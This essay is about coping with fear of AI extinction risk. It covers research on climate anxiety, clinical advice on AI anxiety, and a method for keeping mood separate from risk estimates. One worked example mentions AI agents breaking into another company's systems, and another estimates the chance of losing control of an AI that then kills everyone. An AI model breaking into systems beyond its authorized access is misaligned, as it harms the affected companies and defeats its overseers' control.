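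Research on climate anxiety suggests that the effect of more fear depends on the person. *How Can Climate Change Anxiety Induce Both Pro-Environmental Behaviours and Eco-Paralysis?* reports a study of 394 adults in which anxiety was directly linked with more environmentally friendly behavior. But more anxious people also tended to have less confidence in their own abilities, and lower confidence was linked with less of that behavior. These are only associations, but they fit a comparison the sociologist Sherry Turkle made to the New York Times, as The Week reports. She likened distress about AI to depression over climate change, in which people feel that something is deeply wrong and that acting may be futile. An advocate who wants listeners to act may therefore do better to give them something to do than to frighten them more.

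### A mood for the task at hand

Nate Soares, who made the case for alarm at Harvard, doesn't think people who share his view should be grim all the time. He says many people have an internal "grim-o-meter" that they feel they should adjust to the state of the world, and they may feel guilty if an earthquake somewhere doesn't make them grim enough for long enough. He compares them to a film detective whose jaw tightens as a kidnapped child's danger grows. But the detective has only one case to respond to. Soares guesses that the meter has about seven settings, or twelve at most, which is too few to track the state of a world with billions of people.

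The meter's twelve settings fit the range of possible deaths badly. If the twelfth setting stands for eight billion deaths, each step is worth about 670 million. A 10% chance of extinction, or 800 million expected deaths, moves the meter just past the first setting, and a plane crash or the death of the reader's mother doesn't move it at all. If the reader makes the meter sensitive enough to register the plane crash, it will stay at twelve for as long as the risk of extinction lasts.

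Soares suggests that people match how grim they feel to the work immediately in front of them, so that they are grim when they need to work hard and relaxed when they can rest. They can look at what is wrong with the world, feel resolved to change it and then enjoy a picnic.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because a feeling can be fitting without being required. A widow's grief always fits her loss, but nobody thinks she ought to feel it through every meal. Soares's advice works best, though, for people who already have a task. The unmoved reader already takes his mood from his daily work, and if none of that work concerns AI, he will need some other reminder to act on what he believes.

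Other writers have tried to keep a grim belief and still function. *A Way To Be Okay* (2023) describes how one parent does this while thinking it frighteningly likely that they will die before their child turns twelve. The parent draws on a theory that people are only all right if they have a plan and expect it to succeed. Someone whose plan requires being alive in 30 years may stop expecting it to succeed after hearing about AI, and then become depressed, look for a new plan or deceive themselves. The parent therefore defines success as doing the best they can with what they have. They similarly advise middle-school students not to make their peace of mind depend on a parent admitting to having been unfair.

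This could become a new source of distress for an anxious person, since she can always wonder whether she really did her best. The parent tries to prevent that by warning readers not to blame themselves for not doing things that were never possible. The method also helps with accuracy, because a person whose peace of mind doesn't depend on humanity's survival has less reason to fudge her estimate of whether it will survive.

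*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), written by a new parent, compares the feeling of facing AI extinction to that of having a terminally ill loved one, except that everyone has the illness. The guide calls it legitimate to change a feeling by making one's beliefs more accurate or changing the situation, but not by believing something false or filling one's attention with distractions that make one worse at dealing with the problem. Gratitude journals are probably fine, because they add good things to a person's view without hiding the bad ones. The guide also advises making room for the fear without fighting it, since people can feel it and still enjoy a meal or an hour with a child.

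They have chosen to err on the side of looking at the danger too much, because they think nearly everybody else looks too little. That probably won't restore the balance, since one person's extra hours of dread don't make anyone else pay attention. One commenter thought the approach sounded like OCD, with a lot of mental energy spent rehearsing the case for doom. The commenter suggested spending a few minutes privately believing that the risk was close to zero.

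### When worry does harm

Clinicians are more used to separating ordinary worry from worry that needs treatment. In the review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026), a psychiatrist at Yeungnam University in South Korea, describes fear of AI as a response to stress rather than a diagnosis. Jo identifies five kinds, including dread of a catastrophic future and worries about losing a job or failing to keep up.

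Jo wants clinicians to ask whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat, whether the patient can still tell realistic concerns from fixed, unrealistic ones, and how the fear affects the patient's life. Warning signs include lost sleep, worse performance at work or school, withdrawal from other people, avoidance of anything to do with AI, and suicidal thoughts.

Psychiatrists can't easily judge whether a fear of extinction is in proportion to the threat, because they can't look up how large the threat is. A doctor who treats a 10% estimate as a symptom is making a claim about AI rather than about the patient. The fear's effects on a patient's life are much easier to assess, and they matter whether the risk is large or small. The therapist Jenny Matthews similarly told CBS News that concern is reasonable, and that the question is when the worry is consuming a person's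 days.

The fear of death shows that a fear can need treatment even when the danger is real. Everyone dies, but according to *Effects of different psychosocial interventions on death anxiety in patients*, anxiety about death is linked to clinical disorders only when it becomes excessive. *Death anxiety predicts fear of Cancer recurrence and progression* cites a meta-analysis which found that cognitive behavioral therapy can reduce this anxiety. The therapy worked without convincing patients that they wouldn't die, so a person who can't sleep because of AI can get help before anyone settles how large the risk is.

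Some of the treatments Jo describes suit this fear better than others. Cognitive therapists look for overestimated probabilities, and may have patients use AI tools for small tasks to see how little goes wrong. That makes sense for someone who is afraid to use a chatbot, but not for someone who is afraid of future systems. Acceptance and commitment therapy doesn't depend on the size of the risk. A patient learns to get some distance from the thought by saying "I am having the thought that AI will kill my children", and then to act on what she values while still afraid.

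Much of the practical advice is about how to read about AI. Jo recommends choosing a few reliable sources, limiting the time spent on them and not searching before bed or when anxiety is high. Justin Matthews, also a therapist, told CBS News that people shouldn't research AI out of fear, but should go ahead if they want to understand it. People can follow this advice without ignoring the risk, because the evidence about extinction seldom changes much from day to day and they would miss very little by catching up once a week.

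Jo reports that few studies have tested treatments for AI anxiety, and nobody seems to have run a trial on the fear of extinction in particular. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen, in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, ran a randomized trial, but with patients awaiting surgery. Those who received structured information about AI were less anxious just before their operations than those who received general support for the same length of time. The researchers warn that the effect is probably inflated, because the patients rated their own anxiety and the trial wasn't blinded.

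Distress about climate change is a closer comparison, since it also concerns a large threat that one person can't remove. Lindhe, Berg and colleagues (2024) write in *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* that this therapy has shown promise, though for their own study they interviewed nine people who had taken an eight-week course. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention*, a pilot trial of art and philosophy sessions for schoolchildren, found no benefit over a control group and no sign that talking about the climate made the children more anxious. Therapists who treat fear of AI extinction therefore mostly rely on what works for other fears.

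### Two ways to spoil an estimate

Someone who wants her feelings and beliefs to match can cheat by changing the belief. A reader who can't sleep because she thinks the risk of extinction is 10% may read a cheerful article, decide that the risk is really 2%, and sleep. Her new estimate is justified if the article gave her a good reason for it, but not if she only found its tone comforting.

People may also be tempted to *raise* their estimate of the risk to feel better, though the reason is less obvious. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, written by a parent, describes its author's own temptation to do this. People often prefer a certain bad outcome to an uncertain one that is less bad, and someone who has concluded that everyone will die no longer has to live with not knowing. Bad news also hurts that person less because they have already given up hope.

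Strong feelings can raise an estimate even without such a motive. The same parent says that being depressed makes all their predictions gloomier. They also warn against mistaking the strength of an emotion for certainty, as when a man is so angry about his stolen lunch that he feels sure which colleague took it.

A career can have the same effect. A woman who left a well-paid job to work on AI safety may find it painful to lower her estimate of the risk of extinction from 20% to 1%, because her sacrifice would seem to have been for nothing. She can relieve some of this pressure by noticing that a 1% risk is still plenty of reason to work on the problem if her work makes any difference. An engineer who has spent ten years building AI is under pressure to keep his estimate low, and he may find that pressure harder to relieve, since he would be uncomfortable having contributed to even a 1% risk.

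People could avoid many of these distortions if they stopped treating feelings as beliefs. *conviction without self deception* discusses a swimmer who feels convinced before a race that she will win. Her conviction is a feeling, so she can have it and swim her best while still knowing that the woman in the next lane is faster. In the same way, someone can feel determined, cheerful or terrified and still put the risk at 10%.

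### Keeping mood and estimate apart

A short procedure can help:

1. Write down the estimate and the reasons for it.
2. Write down the feeling separately, along with what set it off.
3. Look at the estimate again in a different mood.
4. Change it only for a reason you can state.

The last rule would have required nurses who could spot infected babies before they could explain how to ignore their own worry. But nobody has had the nurses' kind of practice with extinction, so a reader loses very little by ignoring hunches about it that she can't explain. People prone to obsessive checking may turn the procedure into another ritual unless they fix the dates for it in advance, perhaps once every three months.

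People can also use the notes to see how mood affects their estimates. If a woman's estimates average 25% on bad days and 8% on good days, and she gives the same reasons each time, the 17-point difference comes from her mood.

The terrified reader starts at midnight on a Sunday by writing down her estimate of the risk, which has risen from 10% in August to 40%. She gives three reasons: the companies are racing each other, nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. She also notes that she feels sick with dread, that the dread started with a video her cousin sent her at eleven o'clock, and that she has slept badly all week.

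On Wednesday, after a good night's sleep, she goes through the list. She knew about the race and the control problem in August, so her 10% already included them. She also knew about the break-in, but she realizes she never asked what it implied. She had assumed companies could keep a dangerous system contained while they tested it, and now she is less sure. She can state that reason and a friend could argue with it, so she moves to 13%. She has found nothing to support the other 27 points, which probably came from the video and the lack of sleep.

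She may be just as frightened with an estimate of 13%, because the procedure is meant to protect her estimate, not to calm her down. To ease the fear, she can limit her reading about AI to Saturday mornings. If she still can't sleep after a few weeks, she should see a doctor, whatever the right estimate is.

The unmoved reader writes down 1%. His reasons are that chatbots make silly mistakes and that scientists would have raised the alarm if the danger were real. He also notes that he was bored and was reading the argument on a crowded train. He can't easily put himself in a different mood, so he waits for one. A month later, an AI agent takes an afternoon to finish a job he had expected to take him a week, and he gets out his notes while still a little shaken.

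Neither reason holds up. The first is about today's systems, whereas the argument is about future ones, and the second is false, since Hinton and others have raised the alarm. But being shaken isn't a reason to jump to 20% either. He goes through the steps of the argument and estimates a 40% chance that people will lose control of a very capable AI and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes 4%. A week later he is bored again, but he still thinks 4% is right.

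He doesn't have to feel anything about it. People lock their doors at night without being afraid of burglars, and he can decide what to do about a 4% risk in the same way. He might plan to ask candidates about AI before he votes, and put a reminder in his calendar because he knows he won't worry enough to remember without one.
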